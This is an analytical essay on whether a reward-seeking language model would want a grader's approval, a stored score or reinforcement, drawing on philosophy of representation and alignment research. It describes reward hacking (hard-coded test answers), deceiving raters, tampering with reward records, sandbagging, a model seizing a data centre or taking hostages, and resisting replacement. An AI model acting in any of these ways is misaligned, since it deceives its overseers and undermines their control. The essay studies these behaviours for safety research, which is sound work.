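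So the signal means something like "the grader will pass this". The desire that makes the model act on the signal has the function of getting the pass, and on Papineau's account of desire, a pass would satisfy it. On this argument, the content is the grader's verdict and not the quality of the program, because a correct function failed if one of the tests contained a wrong answer, and a function that worked only for the eight test lists passed.

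But the second step also mentions a stored score and an update, and the consumer would not have survived without them. If a fault erased a pass before the training software read it, that pass reinforced nothing. A pass also reinforced nothing if every other attempt at the task passed. It is therefore unclear why the content should stop at the verdict.

A defender of the approval reading can borrow two replies from the debate about the frog. Millikan excluded infected flies and waiting crows from the frog's content because nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about them. Likewise, nothing in the request, the tests or the draft indicates whether a fault will corrupt the model's score. This reply works less well for the other attempts, since a task that looks easy is some evidence that they will all pass. The second reply uses Papineau's idea of a specific function. The model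 has done its own job once the grader passes the program. Storing the score and changing the weights are jobs for the developer's software, much as digestion is a job for the frog's stomach.

I think the second reply is the more important one, and it depends on where we draw the boundary of the model's job.

The boundary isn't obvious. Someone who favours the stored-number reading would put it at the record, because the training software reads the record and not the verdict.

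### Neander's theory and the visible signs of grading

On Neander's theory, the signal represents something earlier in the causal chain than the verdict. She held that a sensory state represents what the system was selected to respond to. The model's signal responds to text, such as a test file, a list of marking criteria or a sentence in the request. It cannot respond to the verdict, which comes later and which the model normally never sees, whereas a frog sees the fly before eating it. So the signal means something like "this draft fits the visible tests", and the model has made no mistake if the draft then fails a hidden test.

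In the experiment in *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a hint in the prompt attached a reward to odd numbers, against the user's instruction. By the end of the training that preceded o3's safety training, the model often followed the hint if its label was "reward", "score" or "grade", but not if the label was "cost" or "loss". It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the user. A model that wanted the reviewer's approval should have obeyed the user, so this model seems to have been responding to the label itself.

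Other results from the same experiment fit Neander's theory less well. The model often persuaded itself that the threat of review was a bluff, so it was thinking about the people behind the prompt. It also followed the hint when the experimenters wrote it in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. A model that can recognise a marking rule in almost any form is a good candidate for Dretske's argument about animals that keep learning new signs of the same distant thing. But the argument shows only that the model represents something behind the signs, and that something could be a judgment or a number.

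Neander's theory is also limited here because it concerns sensory states. It could identify what the model takes as a sign of grading, but not what the model wants from the grader.

### Whose approval?

In the median task, the model could want a pass from the test script, a good opinion from a person who rates its work, or the approval of the developer. A correct function would normally get all three. A function that works only for the eight test lists would pass the script, and perhaps get a good opinion from a rater who looked only at the test results, but a developer who read the code would not approve of it. Millikan's theory supports the first reading, because the script's result determined the score.

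However, a script has no opinions, so it is odd to say that it approves of anything. One reply is that "approval" only means a favourable verdict, which a script gives when it returns 1.0. This saves the approval reading, but the verdict is itself a number, so the approval and stored-number readings then differ only over whether the model wants the number that the script returned or the one that the training software later reads.

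Another reply is that the model wants the approval of the people who wrote the script, although their opinions affected the score only through the tests, and training followed the tests when the two differed. Or the model might mistakenly believe that a script can be pleased. A person can want to please a god that doesn't exist, and a model that learned about graders from stories about teachers could want a script to be pleased with it. Nothing would ever satisfy that desire, so its content couldn't come from past successes. It would have to come from the concepts that make up the desire, which the model would have learned in pretraining.

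The objection is weaker when the grader is a language model, which can read an answer and explain what is wrong with it, and it does not apply when the grader is a person.

Højmark and colleagues tested versions of o3 on cases in which the model believed that the grader wanted one thing and the user or OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. Versions from later in training sided with the grader more often. This suggests the grader's approval matters more to such a model than the developer's, though the model may not clearly distinguish the two. According to a comment under *A Toy Environment*, the o3 version often justified misbehaving by reasoning that the developer wanted to see whether it was "cunning" enough. It may have treated the grading rule as a clue to what the developer really wanted.

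The user's approval is a poor candidate for a different reason. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* says that Anthropic's Opus models tend to make their work look more successful than it is. Users can easily get Opus to acknowledge that they dislike this, but can hardly ever get it to stop. The essay concludes that the behaviour is a reflex left over from training, not a flexible attempt to satisfy anyone. In the discussion, its author agreed that models do adapt to what they believe a grader wants, so the reflexes are an objection only to the claim that approval-seeking explains all of a model's behaviour. A defender of the approval reading could say that Opus is still trying to please a grader from its training, one that ignored users' complaints. They would need to show that the behaviour changes when Opus's beliefs about the grader change.

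### Cotra's scenario

The best-known description of a model that learns to please human graders is Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, to do scientific research. Alex first learns to predict and imitate, then goes through reinforcement learning on tasks ranging from mathematics puzzles to business advice. Much of the reward comes from people who judge its work.

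Alex comes to understand its own training in detail, including the psychology of the people who rate it. Cotra compares it to an English student who knows how a professor's political views affect the marks. The raters have biases and make mistakes, so Alex sometimes gets more reward by misleading them than by being honest. Cotra says that if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would probably have scored better by hiding any discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. She calls this strategy "playing the training game". Alex makes its behaviour look as good as possible to Magma and knowingly goes against Magma's intentions whenever that brings more reward. More careful raters would change what Alex has to do to fool them, but probably wouldn't remove every opportunity to do so.

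Magma then puts many copies of Alex to work, and they advance technology so fast that people can no longer follow what they are doing. At this point it matters what "reward" means to Alex, and Cotra considers three possibilities:

- If Alex cares about the number in Magma's records, it could seize the data centre and edit the number.
- If it cares about certain people entering a high number, it could take them hostage and force them to.
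- If it cares about people believing that it is doing a good job, it could control everything they see, with invented logs and bug reports, or alter their beliefs directly with drugs or brain surgery.

Only the last of these is approval in the ordinary sense. A hostage who types in a perfect score has not judged the work favourably. The hostage case falls between the approval and stored-number readings, because Alex wants a person to do the grading but doesn't care what that person thinks.

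Cotra doesn't choose between the three, because she expects a sufficiently powerful Alex to take control on most interpretations of reward. When a reader asked why an AI would value reward for its own sake, she said she was agnostic about that. She claimed that training would favour working out how to get the most reward, a strategy that models with many different motives could follow. Her scenario therefore shows what an approval-seeking model might do, but gives no reason to think that Alex would want approval rather than one of the alternatives. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, which returns to the scenario, lists reward and approval as separate drives that Alex might have.

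### Approval won by deception

People have already given a machine approval they would have withdrawn if they had known more. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an experiment in which developers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The claw learned to sit between the camera and the ball, where it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the human raters rewarded it.

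The claw's case separates two things that a more sophisticated model could want, even if the claw itself had no idea of its raters. One is approval as given, the judgment the grader actually makes. The other is informed approval, the judgment the grader would make with all the relevant facts. The claw got approval as given without informed approval, and training reinforced its behaviour anyway. If a reward-seeking model had a history with many such cases, Millikan's theory would imply that it wants approval as given, and approval from a deceived grader would satisfy it. If its graders had never made a mistake, the two kinds of approval would always have occurred together, and its history would give no reason to favour either.

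Developers can make deception less rewarding by correcting scores afterwards. In the comments under her essay, Cotra described a developer who discovers that an action was worse than it seemed, goes back to change its reward, and runs the update again. Training then favours actions whose reward is still high after every correction. A model has less to gain from fooling a rater if a careful auditor will look later, though it still has something to gain from fooling the last auditor. Cotra added that such a model might accept low rewards for a while if it could eventually take over the data centre and raise them itself.

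A reader objected that this last step assumes the model values its "reward registers", where its rewards are stored. If it instead valued things that human feedback had consistently rewarded, such as not hurting people, it would gain nothing by editing old rewards. Cotra replied that the model wouldn't have to value reward itself, because wanting something that high reward leads to, such as more copies of itself, would have the same effect. The reader accepted that a model would learn from corrections to care about the longer term, but still thought it might end up with a long-term version of wanting to make people smile.

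The approval reading changes the reader's objection. Editing the record would not satisfy a model that wanted a favourable judgment, since no one's opinion would have changed. The model would have to influence the auditors instead.

In the median task, a model that wanted approval as given would write a real median function if that were the easiest way to impress the rater. Otherwise, it might store the eight expected answers and disguise them as a general method. A model that wanted informed approval would point out any shortcut it took, because it would not value praise from a rater who didn't know about the shortcut.

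Meinke suggests a related possibility, in which a reward-seeker tries to do what a good grader would reward if there were one in its situation. He thinks such a model might behave well in new circumstances. But developers would have to train it with the graders they actually have, and whenever those graders reward a mistake, training favours a model that tries to satisfy them over one that tries to satisfy an ideal grader.

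## The view that the model wants the stored number

If a model wants the stored number, editing the record would give it exactly what it wants, whereas a model that wanted approval would not be satisfied. Højmark and colleagues list reward and the grader's approval as separate things a model might value for their own sake. Much of the mathematical theory of AI concerns agents that value only reward, meaning a number they receive.

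### AIXI

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, an ideal that no computer could run. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes how it interacts with its world in cycles. In cycle k, the agent takes an action, and the world sends back an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent's goal is to maximize the sum of its rewards over a lifetime of m cycles.

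AIXI doesn't know how its world works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far. It then rates each plan for the rest of its life:

value of a plan = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

The sum is over every program q that fits the past. The length of q in bits is ℓ(q), and the rewards are those q would produce if the agent followed the plan. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan, receives an observation and a reward, discards the programs that predicted something else, and rates the plans again.

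Hutter reports a proof that no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every computable world and better in at least one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as optimal on average, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected reward across all computable worlds when simpler worlds are weighted more heavily. AIXI can still do badly in a particular world. In Hutter's "HeavenHell" example, the first action determines whether the agent gets full reward or none for the rest of its life, and an agent with no prior information can only guess.

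The formula doesn't refer to a grader, or to whether the agent deserved its reward. Hutter wrote that sufficiently intelligent agents might therefore manipulate or threaten their human teachers to get more reward, and that AIXI might hack into the reward feedback directly. But he thought AIXI would probably resist hacking, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help it survive.

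### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers agents modelled on AIXI that can alter their own inputs through a "delusion box". At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and writes a program for the box. The box runs this program on the observation and reward coming from the world, and the agent receives the result.

An agent that maximises reward will tell the box to replace every reward with 1, the highest possible. It may hold back while it is unsure that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work if there is one. Then:

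- Using the box is worth more than P × 1.
- Not using it is worth less than P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1.

So the agent will start using the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 0.67 if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and about 0.91 if it earns 0.9. The threshold rises with what honest work earns, but as long as that average is less than 1, enough evidence will persuade the agent to use the box.

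Ring and Orseau argued that two other agents would use the box as well. One has a goal that a certain series of observations would satisfy, so it can feed itself those observations. The other wants to predict its inputs correctly, so it can feed itself predictable ones. An agent that wants to learn about its world would not keep using the box, because it can't learn anything new about the world from its own program.

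The problem therefore affects agents whose goals depend only on their inputs, whether or not those goals involve reward. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends giving an agent a goal about the world as the agent models it. An agent with this kind of goal about its health has no reason to feed itself false reports that it is healthy. On the approval reading, a reward-seeking model is more like this agent, because it cares about a judgment that somebody or something else really makes.

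Ring and Orseau then let the world rewrite the agent's code. In the simple case they considered, the only possible replacement was a "simpleton" that always did the same thing and got no reward. A reward maximiser's best behaviour was then the same as that of an agent that wanted only to survive. With the box set to 1, the agent gets full reward for as long as its code is intact, so it only has to protect the code. It can still observe the world, since it changes only the reward. This weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs, because the agent can hack its reward and look after itself at the same time. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter still thought AIXI would probably not hack its reward, but he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. He, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne later argued that a sufficiently advanced agent probably would interfere with its reward.

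Hutter, Ring and Orseau define their agents as wanting a high number, so these constructions show what such an agent would do, but not whether training would make a language model want one.

They do make it clear that the agent wants the number that comes out of the box, not the one that goes in. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain why the number an agent receives is easy to specify for AIXI and hard to specify for real agents. AIXI is like someone playing a video game, who sees the game only on the screen and affects it only through the controller. A real agent is part of the world it acts on and has no such well-defined channels. A language model does have a channel for text, but its score normally goes to the training software, so there is no final point before the model at which to identify the number it receives.

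### Would it matter if the model could see its score?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a "received" signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) points out that "received" is ambiguous. The signal might be something the agent observes or could calculate from its observations, or an outside observer might supply it separately. AIXI's reward is part of what it observes, while a language model's is normally supplied separately.

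Some alignment researchers have suggested that an agent would be more likely to form a goal about the reward signal if it saw its reward during training. Suppose humans had evolved with a small light at the edge of their vision that came on whenever they did something that increased their number of descendants. The light would have helped them tell good plans from bad ones, so evolution would have favoured people who paid attention to it. Some of them might have come to want the light on, and later found a way to switch it on directly.

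A developer could add such a light to the median task by joining ten coding tasks into one episode and showing the model each score before the next task. Each score would come too late to help with the program just submitted, but if the median function scored 0.75, the model might take more care over unusual inputs in the next task. Training would then strengthen whatever part of the model kept track of the displayed score, which would be a good reason to say that this part represents the score and not just grading in general.

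Still, the model could represent the score without wanting it to be high. Drivers watch the speedometer because they care about their speed, not the position of the needle. Similarly, a model that wanted approval could use the displayed score to find out whether it had approval.

*Self-dialogue: Do Behaviorist Rewards Make Scheming AGIs?* includes an argument that a model would want the reward itself. Suppose a machine gives you a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes overhead. You would start to want the cookies, rather than wispy clouds for their own sake, and you would open the machine and take the cookies if you could do so without bad consequences. A model whose reward depends on a grader's verdict should likewise want the reward, and should ignore the verdict once it can get the reward some other way.

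The comparison works best for an agent like AIXI. You know what cookies taste like, but a language model has usually never encountered its score. Even then, you might want the taste rather than the cookie itself. Mallen describes a "wireheader" in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the essay that introduced the term "fitness-seeker". A wireheader cares about patterns of activity inside itself that training has tied to success, much as evolution tied happiness to things that were good for us.

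### The wrongly recorded pass

Another argument for the stored-number reading doesn't require the model to see its score. It starts from what the training software responds to.

Suppose four attempts at the median function all fail, but a fault records a 1 for one of them. That attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, just as a correct function would have had, so the software makes it more likely. Now suppose two of the four attempts are correct, but a fault records a 0 for one of the correct ones. Its advantage is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3, so the software makes it less likely even though it passed the grader's check.

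If we hold the scores of the other attempts fixed, the verdict makes no difference to the update once we know the score:

P(reinforced | score and verdict) = P(reinforced | score)

In Mallen's terms, the score "screens off" everything that came before it. A defender of the stored-number reading can then use Sober's distinction to argue that there was selection *of* approved programs but selection *for* high scores. Most of the programs that training reinforced had the grader's approval, just as the balls that reached the bottom of Sober's toy were green. But training reinforced them because their scores were high, and it would have reinforced a rejected program with the same score.

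The obvious objection is that such faults are rare. Nearly all the programs that training reinforced had actually passed, so reinforcement normally resulted from the grader's approval.

Rarity alone is a weak objection, because Sober's distinction applies even if the toy never contained a small red ball. Millikan's theory doesn't depend on frequency either. An edible moth would have fed a frog as well as the usual fly, and a wrongly recorded pass reinforces a program as strongly as a real one.

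A better objection is that the grader's approval usually caused the high score, whereas a ball's green colour did nothing to get it through the holes. Selection can favour something for a series of effects, each causing the next, as it did with the haemoglobin of Neander's antelopes. Training could have selected for both approval and high scores in the same way.

Another problem with using faults as evidence about motives is that a fault can reward different motives equally. Suppose one model wants approval and another wants a high score. Both write the same median function with the same bug, and a fault records a pass for each. Training strengthens whatever led each model to write the function, which is the desire for approval in the first and the desire for a high score in the second.

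Training favours one desire over the other only when they lead to different actions. For example, a program might be able to change its own score after the grader has rejected it. A model that wanted a high score would use this opportunity and be reinforced for it, while a model that wanted only approval would leave the score alone and get no reward. Such successes would be much stronger evidence for the stored-number reading than random faults are, but a model must first find such an opportunity and try it.

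### Which number?

Even if the argument from selection worked, it wouldn't identify a single number. Mallen describes a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, which developers train to rate answers. In an invented example, the median function passes six of its eight tests, the reward model gives it 0.60 for readability, the software subtracts 0.10 for rambling, and the other attempts have an average total of 1.00.

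| Number | Value | Would a fault that raised it make the program more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| Test score | 0.75 | Yes, if it happened before the software calculated the total |
| Reward model's score | 0.60 | Yes, if it happened before the software calculated the total |
| Total in the buffer | 1.25 | Yes |
| Copy of the total in the log | 1.25 | No |
| Advantage | 0.25 | Yes |

Raising the copy in the log does nothing to the weights, but Mallen points out that a desire for a high number there can still do well in training. If the model's best way to raise that number is to pass the tests, it will pass them, and training will reinforce the desire. The desire becomes a handicap only if the model has a chance to edit just the log and spends its effort on that.

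A desire for the total is also hard to distinguish from a desire for the advantage. If a model can't affect the other attempts, each point it adds to its total adds one point to its advantage, so it would write the same program with either desire. The two desires would lead to different behavior if the model could sabotage the other attempts. Suppose four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. If it could make the second fail, its advantage would rise to 1, while its score would stay at 1. Mallen mentions models that want to do better than the other attempts as another kind of fitness-seeker, and thinks training could select for such sabotage if a model discovered it.

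A very high number may not reinforce an action more than a moderate one, because many training systems limit how much a single update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Suppose a score of 1 already produces the largest change allowed. A gamble that scores 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise averages 2, so a model that wanted the highest average score would choose it over a safe approach that always scores 1. But training would tend to reinforce the safe approach more.

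The argument from selection was that the model would want the score rather than the verdict because the score is closer to the change in the weights. But the advantage is closer still, so the same reasoning suggests that the model would want the advantage rather than the total in the buffer. In his Redwood Research essay, Mallen considers it plausible that a model would seek the literal reward variable, but he also counts a model as a reward-seeker if it wants something just before that variable in the chain, such as the score that the reward model would give.

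### Money and bank balances

People want money without caring which number in a bank's database represents it. Suppose Ann wants money, and her bank moves its accounts to a new computer. She will then want a high balance on the new computer and lose interest in the old one. If the bank's app mistakenly shows an extra million that the bank won't let her spend, she hasn't got what she wanted. Ben, more strangely, wants one particular entry on the old computer to be high, whatever the bank does with it. An extra million there would delight him even if he could never spend it.

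A model could want a high score in either of these ways. If it were like Ben, it would want a high number in a particular place, but it is hard to see why training would produce that desire. Developers can move their records without changing which programs they reinforce, and little in a coding task indicates where the records are.

A model like Ann would want a high value for whichever number the training software uses as the reward. It would ignore the log, and if the developer moved the scores to a new database, it would care about the scores there. I think this is the most defensible version of the stored-number reading because it gives a reason for caring about one number and not another. But the reason is that the software uses that number to update the weights, so this version partly depends on the update.

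Wanting the stored number still differs from wanting the update. If every attempt at the median function scores 1, the software makes no update. A model like Ann has the high score it wanted, but a model that wanted reinforcement would not get it.

The distinction affects a proposal in *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*. If an AI wants a high score from a grader, its developers could arrange for it to get one without changing the deployed model's weights. That might satisfy a model that cares about graders' scores regardless of how they are used. But a model like Ann might consider such a score worthless, because no training software would ever use it.

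## The view that the model wants to be reinforced

Ann wants money, so she cares about whichever entry her bank will act on. If a model cares about a score only because the training software will act on it, perhaps the model wants the software to act. On the update reading, a model that has just written a median function wants the coming change to its weights to make it more likely to write that function again, and a high score is just the usual way to get this.

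Alex Mallen makes the main argument for taking seriously the view that the model wants to be reinforced. His argument is about which desires training would strengthen.

### Mallen's causal graph

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", meaning computations that affect what it does. A pattern might be a habit of checking for empty lists or a desire for high scores. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the model's actions. If a model handles empty lists correctly 90% of the time with the habit and 20% without it, the habit has a lot of influence. Training selects a pattern by increasing its influence.

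Mallen draws a graph of what a pattern's actions can cause during training. For a coding agent, the central part is roughly:

good test results → high reward in training → influence in the deployed model → long-term power

To predict how much influence a desire will gain, we ask what a model with that desire would do, then follow the arrows from those actions to influence in the deployed model. Suppose one of the eight tests for the median function contains a wrong answer. A model that wants its function to be correct will fail that test. A model that wants reward will write whatever passes, so its desire gains more influence. No desire can gain more in this simple graph, because actions affect influence only through reward. But a model that wanted influence itself would also write whatever passes, and its desire would gain just as much influence.

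Mallen built on this in his essay on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research, where he gives two reasons for thinking reward-seekers are plausible. Wanting reward is a single goal that applies to every task, so every task can strengthen it. And unlike a schemer's goal, it doesn't depend on a further plan that the model never carries out in training. Both reasons apply equally to wanting a high return on one action, or wanting influence over the deployed model, so Mallen concludes that anyone who expects reward-seekers should take these other fitness-seekers seriously too.

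He doesn't claim that training must produce any of them. Many current models probably never happen to try cheats during training that would have raised their scores. A model may therefore end up with a desire that training favours less than some alternative.

The argument also supports a weaker claim than the update reading requires. Mallen describes models as motivated in order to predict their actions, without implying that they contain motive-like mechanisms. He says a return-seeker needn't work out how to maximise return every time, as long as it behaves as though it wants return. But a model could behave as though it wanted reinforcement while thinking only about scores.

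### Why a later link screens off an earlier one

Once we know the stored scores in a group, also knowing the grader's verdict gives us no further information about the update. Mallen makes the same point about return, the discounted sum of the rewards that follow an action.

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the software reinforces each action in proportion to its return. The total reward for the episode therefore makes no difference once we know the return:

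P(reinforced | return and total reward) = P(reinforced | return)

Suppose a developer scores the median task in two stages, first an outline and then the program, with γ = 0.9, so the later score counts slightly less. The model can polish the outline, or leave it rough and save its effort for the program.

| First action | Outline score | Program score | Total reward | Return on the first action |
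|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish the outline | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.99 |
| Leave it rough | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.955 |

A model that wanted the highest total would leave the outline rough, whereas a return-seeker would polish it. Training would reinforce polishing more strongly.

Developers can also separate the two on purpose. Mallen describes a technique that adds a separate approval score to the return on each action, which lets the developer reinforce one action without reinforcing the rest of the episode. He thinks return-seekers might be safer than models that seek reward for the whole episode, since it is hard to take over anything with a single action. But he finds return-seeking less plausible if each action is a single token (a word or piece of a word), because the model can do so little computation per token.

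### One score, several updates

When the only reward comes at the end of the episode and γ is 1, return and reward are equal. The stored score and the update can still differ, because the software compares attempts with one another. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used method for this, group-relative policy optimization or GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used it to train a reasoning model with 16 attempts per question. The calculation is:

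advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. If one of four attempts at the median function succeeds, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about 1.73.

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
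|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – |

In the last row, the standard deviation is also zero. *OR Else* (Rane, Tyagi and Manry, 2026) gives a version of the formula that replaces a zero in the denominator with a small positive number, so the advantage is 0.

The exact figures depend on the method. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) removes the division by the standard deviation to avoid a bias, and JetBrains also omits it. But under all of these methods, the only success in a group of four attempts gets three times the advantage that each success gets when three of the four succeed.

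All ten successes in the table have a stored score of 1. A model that wanted a high number would be equally satisfied with each of them, while a model that wanted reinforcement would much prefer to be the only success and would get nothing from a group in which everyone passed. Such groups are common. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the probability that all the attempts in a group get the same mark:

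pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

Here p is the model's chance of success and G is the number of attempts. If a model gets the median function right 99% of the time, about 85% of its groups of 16 attempts will be unanimous. Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight attempts on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems.

The advantages in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, so the software can't reinforce all four attempts, and a model that wants reinforcement has to outscore copies of itself. Suppose one attempt finds a way round a fault in the testing software and could leave a note for the others. Unlike a number-seeker, an update-seeker would have a reason to withhold the note, because every attempt that the note helped to succeed would reduce its own advantage.

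Attempts at a coding task normally can't help or hinder one another, and then subtracting the group's mean doesn't change which answers training favours on average. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, studied training in which one attempt's reward does depend on the others. Developers use such rewards when they want varied answers. For example, suppose 60% of people answer yes to a survey question, and the developer wants the model to answer yes about 60% of the time. With two attempts per question, a suitable reward is:

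reward = 2 × the share of people who gave this answer − 1 if the other attempt gave the same answer

A number-seeker and an update-seeker would answer differently:

- **Number-seeker.** If the other attempt says yes 70% of the time, yes earns 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5 on average, and no earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Neither answer is better, so two number-seeking attempts could settle at 70% yes.
- **Update-seeker.** Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the attempts agree, both lose 1 and the difference is zero. If they disagree, yes is ahead by 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. An update-seeker would always say yes.

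Gao and colleagues trained a model on real survey questions, with two attempts per question, and it converged on the majority answer. Its squared error against the human answers rose from 0.20 to 0.49. When they used a different calculation that credited each attempt for its effect on the other, the error fell to 0.08.

Training can therefore favour what an update-seeker would do over what a number-seeker would do, without any fault or tampering. This supports Mallen's argument about selection, but it doesn't show that the model wanted reinforcement, because the updates would have made majority answers more likely even if the model didn't know how the software compared its attempts.

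### Food or fitness?

Gao and colleagues liken group-relative training to natural selection in a small population. Such selection can favour spite, because an animal that harms itself a little and its rivals a lot may still leave a larger share of the next generation. In psychology, *Model-based estimates for operant selection* (Borgstede and Anselme, 2024) analyses changes in animals' behaviour using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

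The update reading has an awkward parallel if reinforcement is to a model's behaviour what reproduction is to a frog's traits. Eating a fly nourishes the frog, which helps it leave offspring that inherit its fly-detecting cell. Once we know how many offspring a frog left, learning how well it ate doesn't help us predict how far its traits spread. If this kind of screening off determined content, the cell's firing would represent fitness rather than food.

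Philosophers don't usually consider this a serious candidate. Artiga's examples of what a dragonfly's prey-detecting neurons might represent include prey, a flying insect, a small target and a black dot. Papineau's discussion of vervet monkeys suggests where the argument goes wrong. Survival helps to determine what their "eagle" call represents, but the call represents an eagle. Likewise, reinforcement could explain why a model's desire is for a pass or a high score without being what the model desires.

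Creatures also rarely represent fitness. Nothing in a frog's nervous system keeps track of how many descendants it will have. People can understand the idea but mostly want other things. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), Mallen lists status, curiosity and wanting children among the human motives that selection favoured. Someone can have all of these without caring how many copies of their genes will exist in a thousand years.

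A defender of the update reading can reply that a language model, unlike a frog, can learn from its pretraining text how developers train such models. Human motives evolved long before anyone had a concept of genetic fitness, so there was no desire for fitness for selection to favor. A language model, by contrast, can have the concept of an update before reinforcement learning begins.

Models sometimes act on what they have read about training. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) describes an experiment with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. To find out whether it would do badly on purpose, researchers trained it on invented documents which said that if it scored too well on a test of its abilities, its developers would make it unlearn them. It sometimes did, but the reason in its written reasoning was unexpected. It wrote that the unlearning had already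 happened and that it wasn't capable enough to do well.

So text can give a model beliefs about its training that affect its behaviour, even if the beliefs are muddled. But such beliefs don't necessarily produce a desire for reinforcement, just as biologists understand genetic fitness very well but few try to maximise their own. Training would favour that desire only if thinking about the update led to better-reinforced actions than thinking about the score. Thinking about the update wouldn't help with the median function, where all the model can do is write the best program it can. It might help with the survey questions, since a model that understood how the software compared its two attempts could go straight to the majority answer.

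### Wanting change and wanting to last

If a model simply wanted its weights to change, an attempt that was the only failure in its group would satisfy it as much as one that was the only success. In a group of four, the only failure has an advantage of −1.73 and the only success has an advantage of +1.73. Bay and Yearick also show that the size of a whole group's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, which is largest when half the attempts succeed. Training is unlikely to strengthen a desire that failure would satisfy so easily.

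It is more plausible that a model would want its present behaviour to persist. This is still different from wanting reinforcement:

| What happens to a successful median function | Does its own result reinforce it? | Does the behaviour persist? |
|---|---|---|
| The other three attempts fail, and nothing interferes | Yes | Yes, more strongly |
| The other three attempts also succeed | No | Yes |
| The other three fail, but updates from other tasks undo the effect | Yes | No |
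| The other three fail, but the developer later scraps this version of the model | Yes | No |

The third case can arise because every task changes the same weights. Each training step for *DeepSeek-R1* combined 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, so each attempt was one of 512 that affected the weights. Clipping, the usual way of limiting how far training pushes a single action, doesn't prevent such interference. Rane and colleagues point out that clipping removes the incentive to push an action further in the favoured direction but doesn't firmly limit how far the model's behaviour drifts overall.

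*Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (Redwood Research, 2026) describes Mallen's influence-seeker, which wants something close to persistence. It wants its current cognitive patterns to be the ones producing behaviour after deployment. If the developer replaced the model with one that wrote identical median functions for different reasons, the influence-seeker would have failed even though the behaviour persisted.

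An influence-seeker could do better than a reward-seeker because developers test a model before deploying it, and may retrain or discard it. A model might therefore gain influence by giving up some reward, for example by refusing a reward that its developers openly offered for bad behaviour.

But Mallen concedes that one of his arguments against schemers also counts against influence-seekers. If a model never needs to give up reward for influence during training, its readiness to do so may fade from disuse. He thinks developers' tests could help preserve that readiness, although they could preserve a schemer's plans in the same way. If the readiness did fade, the model would keep getting high scores, whatever its original reason for wanting them.

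## The view that reward is not the goal at all, or is only evidence of it

The approval, stored-number and update readings all assume that a reward-seeking model wants some part of the reward process. Some researchers doubt that training makes models want reward at all. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx has suggested that a reward signal is evidence of what an agent wants, much as light on the retina is evidence that a fly is there.

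### Turner's test and the pizza

Alex Turner made the best-known case that reward is not the goal in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward. The agent needn't have any idea of reward, so Turner's category differs from that of reward-seeking models.

His test gives different results depending on what "reward" means. In each choice below, the first option brings some kind of reward without a correct program, or without an approved one. All the other attempts at the median function fail.

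| Choice | A model that wants approval | A model that wants a high number | A model that wants reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) A program that works only for the eight test lists, or (2) a correct program that fails because one test contains a wrong answer | First | First | First |
| (1) A rejected program whose score the model changes to 1, or (2) an approved program whose score a fault changes to 0 | Second | First | First |

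A model that wants approval looks like a reward optimiser in the first choice but not in the second. Neither choice distinguishes the stored-number reading from the update reading.

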